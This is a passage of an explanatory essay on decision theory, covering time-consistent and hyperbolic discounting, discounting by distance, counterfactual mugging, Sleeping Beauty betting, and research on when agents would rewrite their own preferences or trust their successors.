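|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 9.1 | 10 |
| Day 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Day 10 | 100 | 60 |

The station at first prefers the larger delivery. It becomes indifferent on day 6 and then prefers the smaller one, although the deliveries haven't changed. This is because, under this rule, waiting one day instead of none halves a good's value, while waiting eleven days instead of ten reduces it by only a twelfth. A station that discounts exponentially may prefer either delivery, but it won't switch. At a discount factor of 0.9 a day, 120 units delivered a day later are always worth 108 units at the earlier date, and at 0.8 they are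 always worth 96.

Many people seem to switch in this way. Lattimore and Hutter cite a 1994 experiment on preferences like wanting $110 in 31 days rather than $100 in 30 days, but $100 today rather than $110 tomorrow. Economists often model this with a simpler function that treats the present differently from all later times. Harris and Laibson, in *Instantaneous Gratification*, give it as 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β below 1. The factor β reduces the value of all future goods by the same proportion, and δ discounts them exponentially with delay. With β = 0.7 and δ = 1, the agent prefers the 120 units to the 100 while both are in the future (84 against 70), but prefers the 100 on day 10, when they are available immediately (100 against 84).

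Caring more about the future can also make an agent inconsistent. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a truly forward-looking person takes account of their overall well-being in all future periods, not just the enjoyment of each moment, and show that such a person must be time inconsistent. A small example suggests why. Suppose today's well-being is today's enjoyment plus 0.6 times tomorrow's well-being. Tomorrow's well-being already includes 0.6 of the next day's, so the weights on enjoyment fall exponentially (1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on). Now add 0.1 times the well-being of the day after tomorrow. The first three weights become 1, 0.6 and 0.46. The first day's delay reduces the weight by 40 per cent and the second by only 23 per cent, because the person now counts the day after tomorrow both directly and through tomorrow's well-being.

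Strotz says a person who expects to switch can either bind the later self or choose the best plan that the later self will actually follow. Lattimore and Hutter work through an example of the second strategy. Today's self weights rewards on days 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2, and tomorrow's self will weight rewards on days 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. Today's self can take a reward of 4 immediately, which it values at 8, or take a reward of 1 and let tomorrow's self choose how to continue. Today's self would like rewards of 1, 1 and 3, which it values at 9. But tomorrow's self would choose 3 on day 2 and nothing on day 3. Today's self values rewards of 1, 3 and 0 at only 5, so it takes the 4.

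Looking ahead like this doesn't always produce a single answer. In the example with the rising rewards, the agent with the two-day horizon could settle on taking the reward on the first odd-numbered day or on the first even-numbered day. No self gains by departing from either plan if the others keep to it. Lattimore and Hutter consider this another reason to use consistent weights.

### Stationarity, invariance and consistency

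*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates three conditions that are easy to confuse. Suppose someone chooses between a smaller payment and a larger one a week later.

- Stationarity: if we delay both payments by the same amount but still ask today, the person's preference stays the same.
- Time invariance: if we delay both payments and also delay the question by the same amount, the preference stays the same.
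- Time consistency: if we delay only the question and leave the payment dates alone, the preference stays the same.

Any two of these imply the third. For example, delaying only the question has the same effect as delaying everything and then bringing the payments forward again. If neither of those steps changes the preference, delaying the question can't change it either.

Each condition can also hold without the other two. A hyperbolic discounter applies the same rule every day, which satisfies invariance but not stationarity or consistency. The station that closes on day 30 satisfies only consistency. A person who discounts by a factor of 0.9 per day of delay on Mondays and 0.5 on Tuesdays satisfies only stationarity, because the discounting is exponential on each day but the factor changes overnight.

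There are two well-known arguments for exponential discounting. The economist Tjalling Koopmans derived it in 1960 from stationarity and several other conditions on preferences at one time, while Strotz derived it from consistency between preferences at different times. As Spohn notes, stationarity and consistency are equivalent if we assume time invariance, so the two arguments roughly converge.

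Halevy tested all three conditions on students at the University of British Columbia. He found the smallest payment that each student would accept in place of $100 a week earlier, in three situations. Students compared today with next week, then week 4 with week 5, and in week 4 they compared the same two dates again. Stationarity requires the first two answers to match, invariance the first and third, and consistency the second and third. Of 117 students in the main experiment, 56 were time consistent, including 15 who weren't stationary. Another 25 were stationary but inconsistent, so a single session would have missed their inconsistency. Only 12 fitted the usual explanation, in which people apply one non-stationary rule every day, and just 3 of those 12 favoured the present. (If we ignore differences of a dollar, about 60 per cent of the students were consistent instead of 48 per cent.)

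Some students may have changed their answers because they were short of cash that week. Others may have doubted at first that a delayed payment would arrive. A student with that doubt might insist on $100 today but accept a week's wait between weeks 4 and 5, because a payer who delivers in week 4 has already proved reliable. If she still accepts the wait when week 4 comes, she is consistent but not stationary. Halevy's results therefore show that a one-off test for hyperbolic discounting is a poor test of whether earlier and later selves agree, but not that half the students had coherent preferences and half didn't.

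Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, objects that invariance is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose you like wine now and then but not every day. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, but you will have some in nine days. You might reasonably prefer to have wine today but not in ten days. This violates stationarity, but you will still not want wine when day 10 comes, so you will agree with your earlier self. You violate invariance only because you will have drunk wine the day before. Schwarz concludes that Halevy's result assumes separability, meaning that the value of a good on one day doesn't depend on what comes before or after it. Halevy says he imposes no such restriction.

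Halevy's proof is valid for a fixed ranking of single dated payments. But the place of "wine in ten days" in the drinker's ranking depends on what she drinks on the surrounding days. The weighted sum at the start of this section also assumes separability, because it adds up what each date contributes. The proportional-weights condition therefore doesn't cover the wine drinker, who can be consistent without such weights.

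Giving up invariance can also help groups. Suppose a station's two crew members discount by 0.9 and 0.5 a day, and the station averages their weights. Its weights for the next few days are 1, 0.7, 0.53 and 0.43, which aren't exponential. If it takes a new average each day, it will reverse its choice between 100 units on day 10 and 120 on day 11. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that preferences that combine several people's in this way can't be stationary but can still be time consistent if they aren't time invariant. The station could achieve this by keeping the weights it calculated for each date on day 0. The patient crew member would then gain influence over time, and by day 10 would in effect have about 350 times as much say as the other.

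### Weights that are nearly consistent

Real agents round their numbers and cut their calculations short, so their weights are rarely exactly proportional. Lattimore and Hutter proved that small departures can do only limited damage. They measure the gap between two selves by adding up the differences between their weights on every date still ahead of both. They then define the agent's regret as the value of the best plan, judged by the first self's weights, minus the value of what the agent actually does when each self follows its own preferences. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

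D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t − 1, t) + ε,

where D(j, k) is the gap between the selves on days j and k, and t is a day after which the rest of the best plan is worth no more than ε to the first self.

A station that discounts by 0.9 a day but considers only fifty days, starting with today, is inconsistent because each morning it takes a new day into account. But if we put all its weights on one scale, where day t has weight 0.9ᵗ, each new day adds very little. The theorem's bound is less than 0.1, while a reward of 1 every day would be worth almost 9 to the first self. For the agent that gave today and tomorrow equal weight and ignored the rest, each self differs from the next by a full unit, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

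The limit can't be lowered much, because Lattimore and Hutter constructed cases in which the regret almost reaches it. In these cases, each self puts off a lasting benefit for a slightly better one. Small disagreements can therefore add up over many steps, so an agent with a long future needs to keep them smaller than an agent with a short one does.

### An argument from not knowing the date

Spohn argues for exponential discounting without comparing earlier and later selves. When someone is unsure what day it is, he averages over the possible dates. Let u(n) be the value of a crate that arrives n days from now. Suppose a station's clock has failed, and the station gives equal odds to a certain date being one or two days away. If the station discounts hyperbolically, with u(1) = 1/2, u(2) = 1/3 and u(3) = 1/4, a crate on that date is worth (1/2 + 1/3)/2 = 5/12, and a crate on the following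 date is worth (1/3 + 1/4)/2 = 7/24.

The second value is 0.7 times the first. If the station knew the date, the ratio would be either 2/3 or 3/4. Spohn assumes that uncertainty about the date shouldn't produce a new discount rate, so the ratio must equal one of the two rates the station would use if it knew the date. But the ratio is always a weighted average of those rates, so it can equal one of them only if they are the same. Repeating the argument for other dates shows that every day of delay must have the same effect, which means discounting must be exponential.

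A hyperbolic discounter will reject Spohn's assumption about the rate. If a box is equally likely to contain two crates or four, the expected number is three, although the box certainly doesn't contain three. A discount rate of 0.7 could be a harmless average of the same kind. Spohn argues in advance that the assumption isn't circular, because it concerns values attached to calendar dates and doesn't directly concern the rates for goods "in n days". That is fair, but he gives little independent reason to accept the assumption, and he is unsure whether his argument adds much to the older ones.

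### Discounting by distance

If exponential discounting keeps a person's successive selves in agreement, we might expect it to do the same for stations A and B. Place consistency is the counterpart of time consistency, and requires parts in different places to rank the same outcomes alike. Suppose each station's weights depend only on distance, and let L be the distance between them. For crates at A and crates at B, station A's weights are d(0) and d(L), and station B's are d(L) and d(0). They are proportional only if

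d(0) / d(L) = d(L) / d(0), so d(L)² = d(0)², and therefore d(L) = d(0).

So the stations agree only if distance makes no difference. This holds whatever the shape of the discount function, because the proof uses only the function's values at 0 and L.

For example, suppose each station discounts by 0.9 for every light-minute. Over ten light-minutes, the weight falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

| Outcome | Value for A | Value for B |
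|---|---|---|
| One crate at A | 1 | 0.35 |
| Two crates at A | 2 | 0.70 |
| One crate at B | 0.35 | 1 |
| Two crates at B | 0.70 | 2 |

A would rather have one crate at A than two at B (1 against 0.70), while B would much rather have the two at B (2 against 0.35). They also disagree when choosing between one crate at B and two at A, but this time B is the one that would accept one crate fewer overall to have one nearby.

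Exponential discounting does work in space when all the goods lie in the same direction. Put A at 0 on a line, B at 10, and two depots at 12 and 15. A crate at the further depot is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, of a crate at the nearer one, whichever station we ask. Now move the depots to 3 and 7. A prefers crates at 3 and B prefers crates at 7. (If the depots lie off to the side, the stations will usually disagree too, because the difference between their distances varies from depot to depot.)

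Exponential discounting keeps a person's Monday and Tuesday selves in agreement because every good they can still affect lies ahead of both, and Tuesday's self is exactly one day closer to each. Tuesday's values are therefore all the same multiple of Monday's, so both selves rank the goods the same way. Stations at 0 and 10 would agree for the same reason if all the depots lay beyond 10. But stations normally care about goods on both sides, including the ones at each other's locations, so the same rule makes them disagree.

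### When the past counts too

A person's selves at different times are in the same position as the two stations if they also care about the past. *The Social Discount Rate* (Caplin and Leahy 2000) illustrates this with a person who multiplies a good's weight by 0.9 for each period it lies in the past or future. In period 0, she gives a good in period 10 a weight of 0.35. In period 10, she gives that good a weight of 1 and a good in period 0 a weight of 0.35. The two stations have the same weights.

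The selves could avoid this conflict only by valuing past goods above present ones, by the same factor that they value present goods above future ones. Caplin and Leahy find that hard to believe, because a thirty-year-old would have to care more about an apple she ate at three than about one she could eat today. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, she would have to care roughly 17 times as much. They think people discount the past instead. Most of us would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than face it this evening. They also argue that if we discount future meals because we may not live to eat them, we have a similar reason to discount past meals that we can't remember. They admit exceptions, such as an experience so good that we're glad to have had it early and remembered it for years.

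One could argue that preferences about the past don't matter, since nobody can act on them. A person whose selves disagree only about the past does keep to her plan, so she passes the plan test. But she fails the ranking test, which covers whole outcomes, including the past. Caplin and Leahy call this retrospective time inconsistency. The disagreement can be large. In the preferred model of *Dynamic Consistency and Regret* (2016), a worker discounts past and future symmetrically and follows his savings plan exactly, but when he retires at 65, he wishes he had saved about three times as much.

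The disagreement can also affect choices if earlier selves take the later ones' regrets into account. Ray, Vellodi and Wang (2017), in *Backward Discounting*, suppose that a person values her life partly as it looks today and partly as it will look at retirement. Suppose a thirty-year-old gives a weight of 0.7 to her present view and 0.3 to the view of her seventy-year-old self, and each self discounts by 2 per cent a year in both directions. Viewed from thirty, a later good counts for less with her present self but more with her retired self, so the combined discount rate is about 1.4 per cent a year at thirty, 0.8 per cent at fifty and close to zero just before seventy.

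She plans to be quite patient at fifty. But when she reaches fifty, her discount rate for the coming year is about 1.1 per cent, so she saves less than she planned unless something commits her to the plan. This looks like hyperbolic discounting, although both views she combines use a constant rate. Ray and colleagues stress that the effect depends on giving special weight to some future self, such as the retired one. Their model also predicts that her impatience will jump when she retires, which hyperbolic discounting does not predict. In the published version, *Past and Future* (2024), memories of past consumption contribute directly to a person's well-being at each moment.

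### Extra weight for a named place or date

An agent can heavily favour some places and times without its parts disagreeing. Suppose both stations give a crate at A a weight of 1 and a crate at B a weight of 2, perhaps because B has a hospital. A has to send most of its supplies away, but the stations never disagree about where a crate should go. Similarly, if Strotz gives his birthday champagne ten times the weight of any other bottle, his selves in June and August will both want to save it for 26 September.

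The weights can even fall with distance if both stations measure it from the same place. If A and B both multiply a crate's weight by 0.9 for each light-minute between it and A, they both give a crate at A a weight of 1 and a crate at B a weight of 0.35. If each station instead measures from "here", the weights become indexical and the stations can disagree.

Exponential discounting measures delay from "now", but it causes no conflict as long as only future goods count. On day i, a good due on day j has a weight of 0.9^(j − i), which equals 0.9^(−i) × 0.9^j. The first factor depends on today's date, but it is the same for every good, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The second is a fixed weight for each calendar date, which every self shares. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that all consistent discounting can be split this way, into a factor for today's date and a fixed weight for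 each calendar date. So if an agent's selves agree about the future, they could all describe their preference for sooner goods without using the word "now".

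## Would an agent that favours itself rewrite its own preferences?

The egoist that is about to be copied wants the copy that later chooses to give two units of pleasure to the other copy, but that copy will take one unit for itself instead. The egoist therefore has a reason to edit its preferences before the copying, if it can. A commenter under *Where do selfish values come from?* concluded that it would want to turn itself into some other kind of agent.

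A small edit would be enough, one that makes the chooser give the other copy's pleasure more than half the weight of its own, so that two units for the other outweigh one for itself. If the egoist adds up the pleasure of both future selves, this edit raises the total from one unit to two, so it is worth giving up anything less than one unit to make it. A minute after the copying, the chooser would see the same edit as a pure loss, because it would give up its own unit for someone it doesn't care about.

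The egoist would therefore change its preferences if it could rewrite itself, which means it isn't reflectively consistent. In *Seeking Collaborators*, the researcher Abram Demski describes the problem of reflective consistency as working out when a predecessor would deliberately modify its successor. The predecessor and successor are usually the same agent at different times, but in the copying case there are two successors.

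### A coin that has already landed

The same conflict can arise without any copying. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines an honest being called Omega that can perfectly predict what people would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. You learn this only after the coin has landed tails, and you will never meet Omega again.

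Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses has an expected value of zero. After the coin lands tails, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing. Nesov rules this out by having you learn of the game too late, so only your way of making decisions can determine whether you pay.

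An agent that would refuse to pay on tails, but could rewrite itself before the toss, would give up any amount less than $4,950 to become an agent that pays. That makes counterfactual mugging a test of reflective consistency. The payment benefits the version of you that sees heads. On tails, that version doesn't exist, whereas the other copy in the egoist's case is a real individual in the next room.

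One commenter objected that a rival being might give $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. If you will meet the rival with probability p and Omega otherwise, being a payer is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. Others replied that someone who has just met Omega has little reason to expect the rival, and that another being who rewards payers is about as likely. The objection does show that an agent has to know something about its environment to know how it should change itself, but it gives an agent that expects only Omega no reason to remain a refuser.

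In a symmetric version of the problem, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other side. Someone who pays ends up with $9,900 either way, and someone who refuses gets nothing. The commenter who proposed this version took it as a sign that caring about your counterfactual selves is more rational. A critic replied that an agent who doesn't care about them has consistent values, and asked what was wrong with that. The critic is right that such an agent gains nothing by paying once the coin has landed, but it would have been guaranteed a gain if it had changed its values before the toss.

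### Three designs for a selfish agent

Wei Dai used Nesov's problem to compare three ways of building an agent that favours itself.

A perception-based agent gets its utility from what it perceives. An example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that tries to maximise a reward signal in its own input. Suppose a simplified AIXI considers only two environments, one where Omega's coin lands heads and one where it lands tails, and gives each a probability of 1/2. When it hears "tails", it lowers the probability of the heads environment to zero. It can now perceive only a loss of $100 or no loss, so it refuses to pay.

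It is less clear what the full version of AIXI would do. It considers every program that could have generated its observations, and commenters disagreed about how to explain Omega's rules to it. AIXI is also uncomputable but models the world as a computable program, so its models can't contain AIXI itself or an exact copy of it.

A narrowing agent has a utility function about the world, but the function changes with experience. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. When it sees tails, it stops caring about the version of itself that sees heads, so it also refuses. This design fits the copying case well, because the egoist cares about both copies at first, and a copy stops caring about the other when it learns something that the other doesn't.

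A fixed agent has an unchanging utility function about the world, which includes a description of the agent detailed enough to distinguish it from everyone else. Wei Dai pairs this design with updateless choice, in which the agent selects its policy using its original probabilities. After the coin lands tails, the agent still gives a weight of 1/2 to the world where the described agent receives $10,000, so it pays. Without updateless choice, an agent with the same utility function would update on "tails", give the heads world a probability of zero, and refuse to pay.

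Only the fixed agent is reflectively consistent, but Wei Dai doubts that people start out as fixed agents, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves. He suggests that we may be perception-based or narrowing agents, or may have been until we changed ourselves into fixed ones.

Several commenters thought that selfishness needed less explanation. One pointed out that we are connected only to our own nervous systems and feel only our own pains. Wei Dai answered that this describes the perception-based design, which has the problem he was trying to solve. Nesov argued that a brain can refer to its owner without a description, because the two are always in the same place. That seems right for ordinary life, but copying gives such a reference two targets. An outside agent, such as a trustee program devoted to the welfare of one named person, could avoid the difficulty. It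 would have no reason to change its aim on learning something new, as long as its builders had specified what to do if somebody copied that person.

### Freezing values or rewinding them

Suppose a narrowing agent gains the ability to rewrite itself after years of observations. Judged by its present values, the best change is to make those values permanent, which turns it into a fixed agent. Wei Dai thinks an AI built this way would do that. A person might instead decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and restore an earlier version of them. Restoring the values from before the first observation would remove the selfishness, because a narrowing agent starts out caring about everyone.

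The restarted stations show that timing matters. Before a station found its nameplate, it valued ten crates at 6 wherever they went. Afterwards, it valued them at 10 if they came to it and at 2 if they went to the other station. Suppose each station will later be able to either draw one crate for itself or release two to the other station.

| When the station considers its choice | Draw one crate | Release two crates |
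|---|---|---|
| Before it reads its nameplate | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| After it reads its nameplate | 1 | 0.4 |

A station that can edit itself before it reads its nameplate will fix its values at 6 and 6, and will later release the crates. If it can edit itself only afterwards, it will fix its values at 10 and 2, and will draw. Either way it ends up reflectively consistent, because it has no further reason to change, so reflective consistency doesn't determine whether to freeze or rewind. Once Station A has read its nameplate, going back to 6 and 6 makes things worse by its present values, so it would need some other reason to do it.

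The same applies to the mugging. A narrowing agent that becomes a fixed, updateless agent just after the coin lands tails will refuse to pay this time, but it will pay in any later game whose coin hadn't landed when it changed.

Wei Dai also suggests, as a third possibility, that we could keep our "irrational" way of deciding because we value having one that isn't too alien to us. He doesn't choose among the three. He finds the question difficult because an AI of the kind he describes would judge its decision theory by that same theory, while people judge theirs by something we call philosophy and don't understand well.

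In 2023, he included the problem in a list of open questions about decision theory. He wrote that indexical values aren't reflectively consistent, and that updateless decision theory deals with this only by assuming that its agents have no such values, although people seem to have them. His claim is too broad if "indexical" covers every utility that depends on a standpoint. The station that adds 5 for being station A has an indexical utility function, but it would gain nothing by removing the 5. A person who discounts future goods exponentially from "now" also has no reason to interfere with tomorrow's self. The problem arises when a change of standpoint changes how the agent ranks outcomes it can affect.

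Wei Dai has also pointed out that an updateless agent can value its copies unequally, as long as the weights never change. Suppose the egoist decides before the copying that copy 1 will always count three times as much as copy 2. If copy 1 is choosing, one unit for itself is worth 3 and two units for copy 2 are worth 2, so it takes the one. If copy 2 is choosing, one unit for itself is worth 1 and two units for copy 1 are worth 6, so it gives them away. This is unfair to copy 2, but the copies agree about every choice, and neither has a reason to edit itself.

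### Is refusing a mistake or a change of heart?

If a narrowing agent refuses Omega because it has stopped caring about the heads version, its reasoning after the toss may contain no error. The researcher Paul Christiano has developed this idea into a general account of updateless behaviour. He thinks most of this behaviour consists of keeping the same preferences, and in particular of still caring about possible worlds that observation has ruled out.

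He begins with a creature whose goals change every midnight. It wants to create beauty on Monday and happiness on Tuesday. On Monday it would stop the coming change if it could. But on Tuesday it has no special reason to return to Monday's projects, and it can pursue happiness without being irrational.

Christiano believes his own preferences change in a similar way. Suppose a bell has an even chance of ringing at 8:00 a.m. At 7:00, if one of his two possible future selves must stub a toe, he doesn't mind whether it is the one who hears the bell or the one who doesn't. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would much rather it were the one who didn't.

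The natural reply is that his preferences haven't changed. He always cared about what happened to him, and he has now found out what that is. To test this reply, Christiano imagines that somebody duplicates him at seven and sends the copies to two cities, and the bell rings in only one of them. Before the duplication, Paul knows that there will be two of him and cares about both. Once a copy has heard the bell, it cares mainly about itself. One could insist that Paul cared about "the real me" all along and didn't know which copy that would be. Christiano doubts that there is a fact about which copy is the real one. He considers the remaining disagreement verbal, because we can say either that the preference changes or that it stays fixed and the meaning of "me" changes.

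His preferences about money he would spend on helping others are more stable. He would still pay $1 to give his counterpart in the other city $2, since the counterpart can do as much good with a dollar as he can. When there is only one city and the bell either rings or doesn't, he thinks people may reasonably differ over whether to keep caring about those in the world that turned out not to be real.

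Christiano applies this to a puzzle with two transparent boxes. The small box contains $1,000. The big box contains $10,000 if a very accurate predictor expected you to leave the small box no matter what you saw in the big one. Otherwise, the big box is empty. You see that it is empty. If you care only about your own future experiences, you seem to have every reason to take the $1,000. But before looking, you would have wanted to commit to leaving it, because people with that commitment find $10,000.

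On Christiano's analysis, seeing the empty box changes your preferences because you stop caring about the versions of yourself who see a full one. You could have prevented this by keeping your eyes closed. The creature that changes at midnight can't prevent its change by avoiding information, because its preferences change then whether or not it learns anything.

This account weakens the charge that refusers are irrational, but it doesn't explain all cooperation between copies. A critic of a similar proposal pointed out that an agent's values come from its utility function, not its decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, a selfish agent might cooperate without caring about its twin, because it expects the twin to make the same choice. Wei Dai accepted that preferences explain much of the disagreement over updateless decision theory, but denied that this makes the dispute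 merely verbal. An agent whose preferences will change still has a reason to stop the change once it can.

DiGiovanni makes a similar concession in *Against dynamic consistency*. The paper holds that each self decides only its own action, but that an earlier self should bind a later one if it can avoid a joint loss that way.

Christiano would want to commit to still caring about his copies after learning which one he is, though he doesn't particularly want to undo changes that have already happened. He thinks the case for preventing a change is unusually strong here, because if your preferences are about to become one of two things at random, it is worth giving something up to have them become a suitably weighted mixture instead. For the restarted stations, the even mixture of "10 here, 2 there" and "2 here, 10 there" is 6 and 6, which is what they started with, so adopting the compromise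 is the same as keeping their preferences unchanged.

One participant in the discussion thought that he had overstated the gains from trade between future selves. If each copy can give up one unit so that the other gets two, both do better when both give. Copies that are similar enough may manage this without any editing, because each can treat its own choice as settling the other's. Editing matters most when only one copy benefits. In the egoist's case, only one copy has a choice, and the edit takes a unit from that copy and gives two to the other. Before the copying, the future selves look better off on average, but afterwards one of them has lost. With the transparent boxes, the edit may not make anyone better off, because it makes the version who finds a full box more likely to exist, and it isn't obvious that this version should be grateful for that.

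Another commenter objected that if later selves are distinct agents, locking in today's preferences looks a lot like brainwashing them into agreeing with you, whereas altruism usually means helping others get what they care about. Christiano largely agreed that an inconsistent creature should treat its predecessors and successors as it treats other agents. But he thought that in the box puzzle, the present self's values are already a reasonable compromise between those of its possible later selves. That answer works for the egoist, who gives weight to both copies before being copied, but not for the creature on Monday, which loves beauty and gives no weight to Tuesday's wish for happiness.

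In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski tries to accommodate both paying and refusing in the mugging. He argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, much as skin and teeth serve the life of the whole animal. Good advice therefore shouldn't set the agent's parts against each other, which favours paying. Yet he allows an agent to refuse if it wants its utility in the real world and not in some other one. Such an agent is unsure what it values partly because it is unsure which world is real, and the coin's result is evidence about that. Demski says he hasn't fully worked this out.

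### What Sleeping Beauty should pay for a bet

How an agent values its other selves can also change the odds at which it bets. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they then give her a drug that makes her forget Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. Philosophers have long disagreed about what probability she should then give to heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake. "Thirders" say 1/3, because she can't distinguish the three possible awakenings and only one of them follows heads.

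Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets this argument aside and asks what she should do. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Since she can't tell her awakenings apart, she makes the same decision every time. Suppose that the price is £x and that all her selves want money for the same cause. On tails she buys twice and gains 2(1 − x), and on heads she buys once and loses x. Her expected gain is

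1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive at any price below £2/3. If she instead cares about the average welfare of her awakened selves, the gain on tails is only 1 − x, because each of the two selves has gained that much. Her expected gain is then 1/2 − x, so she should pay no more than 50 pence.

Selfishness is harder to define than altruism. Armstrong explains why with a case in which a coin toss creates two identical people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, on tails, but only one of them, with equal chances for each, on heads. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty doesn't care about a world that contains only Snow White, so the loss on heads matters to her only a quarter of the time. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty identifies with whoever exists on heads, so the loss matters to her half the time. Neither kind of Sleeping Beauty cares about Snow White on tails.

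| What Beauty cares about | Expected gain from buying at £x | Highest worthwhile price |
|---|---|---|
| A cause that all her selves share | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| The total welfare of everyone | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of her awakened selves | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |
| Herself, defined psychologically | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |
| Herself, defined physically | 1/2 − 3x/4 | £2/3 |

If Beauty averages over other people as well as her awakened selves, the most she should pay depends on how many other people there are. With one other person she should pay up to about 57 pence, and with ten about 65 pence. As the number grows, the price approaches £2/3.

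A thirder would normally pay £2/3 for the coupon, and a halfer £1/2. Armstrong gets both prices without deciding what Beauty should believe on waking, since every calculation gives heads and tails their original probability of 1/2. He regards the absent-minded driver as a variant of the same problem. His approach turns rival views about probability into rival preferences. Wei Dai's list of open questions includes the worry that this may only sidestep the issue, and that someone still has to explain where Beauty's preferences come from.

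Armstrong assumes that an unselfish Beauty can commit her later selves to a decision unless they will forget the commitment or have different preferences. Selfish selves do have different preferences, even if they describe them in the same words, like two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country, right or wrong". For selfish selves, he therefore relies on the further principle that agents should make the same choices in two problems if both offer the same possible combinations of choices, with the same utilities for each agent. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object, because the principle treats the copies' decisions as linked even though neither causes the other.

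Armstrong adds that selfishness isn't stable, because agents that can change their definition of it will be motivated to do so. This could happen, for example, if the coupon costs 60 pence. Suppose Beauty will be psychologically selfish whenever she wakes, and will therefore refuse the coupon. On Sunday she still cares about all the money her later selves will have. By that measure, buying is worth £1 − £0.90 = £0.10 on average, so before she goes to sleep she has a reason to change what her later selves will care about.

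### When an agent leaves itself alone

The opposite question is which agents would have no reason to change themselves. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties isn't motivated to change them, so they repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor. They say an agent at one moment trusts the agent at another if, given the chance, the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second. Trust in this sense depends on which modifications are available. An agent might leave its successor alone when it can make only crude changes, but interfere if it could make finer ones.

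Their simplest theorem concerns an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes a fair world, meaning that a policy's utility depends only on outward behaviour. In a fair world, a robot may lose utility for walking east, but not for the programming language it was written in. Suppose the robot considers rewiring itself with a soldering iron. It could instead pretend to use the iron and then behave exactly as the rewired robot would. The two policies are outwardly the same, so in a fair world they have the same utility. The robot therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, although it may be indifferent.

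Like the paper's other theorems, this one relies on a single utility function that applies whatever the agent observes. It therefore doesn't cover the egoist, whose copies will want different things. The theorem does apply if the egoist first gives both copies fixed weights and then chooses its policy updatelessly. In a fair world, the egoist then has no reason to edit itself again.

Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this result, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust its later self. Real agents leave some thinking for later, so they must rely on decisions they can't yet predict in detail. Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an earlier form of updateless decision theory, in which the agent picks one response at a time and treats its other responses as uncertain.

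Such an agent can get stuck in a bad policy. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and before the second press somebody erases its memory of the first but tells it that this is the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too. The two stations that never launch are stuck in the same way. The agent would have a reason to rewrite itself to avoid this.

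A second theorem rules out the trap by assuming that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's actual one, each action in that policy also looks at least as good when considered alone. The agent then has no reason to modify itself. But its trust in itself comes directly from what the paper calls a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

The third theorem comes closer to real trust. The agent knows that its later self will use the same decision rule, but not what the rule will recommend. The proof needs several further conditions:

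- Each modification changes only one response, and can't force another modification.
- Modifying a response has the same expected utility as making the same outward movements when the policy already contains the new response.
- The agent is certain that the response that looks best alone also belongs to the best pair of responses.
- The agent expects its own rule to do at least as well as the best specific actions would.

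The last condition is very demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* reports that a follow-up paper relaxed a different simplification in the original, which treats self-modification as a separate kind of action that always works as intended. The follow-up allows any action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation.

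An agent that trusts its original policy can still use what it learns. In one variant of the mugging, the best policy set in advance uses the evidence only when Omega's prediction depends on it. Omega uses a coin of unknown bias and lets you watch several practice tosses. It then asks for $10 on heads, and pays $100 on tails if you would have given it the $10. If Omega predicts what you would do after the practice tosses you saw, your best policy takes them into account, and you should pay unless you think the chance of heads is above 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay no matter what they show.

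The problem is harder for agents with limited time to think. Before such an agent has done much reasoning, its beliefs may be almost arbitrary, so it would be unwise to stick to the commitments it would have made then. Demski and colleagues suggest that it should act as if it had updated on the results of its thinking whenever that is an advantage, but they can't yet say what counts as an observation when an agent learns by reasoning. Demski acknowledges in *Coherent Care* that an updateless agent always needs some starting point of this kind, whereas causal and evidential agents can work from their current beliefs.

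## Does disagreement between parts always cost the agent something?

Many decision theorists call incoherent preferences irrational because they can cost an agent money. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to whoever makes it, that is certain to leave the agent worse off. Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes developed the money pump argument in 1955 for a single chooser, and it changes in several ways when the agent has parts.

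### A pump for one chooser

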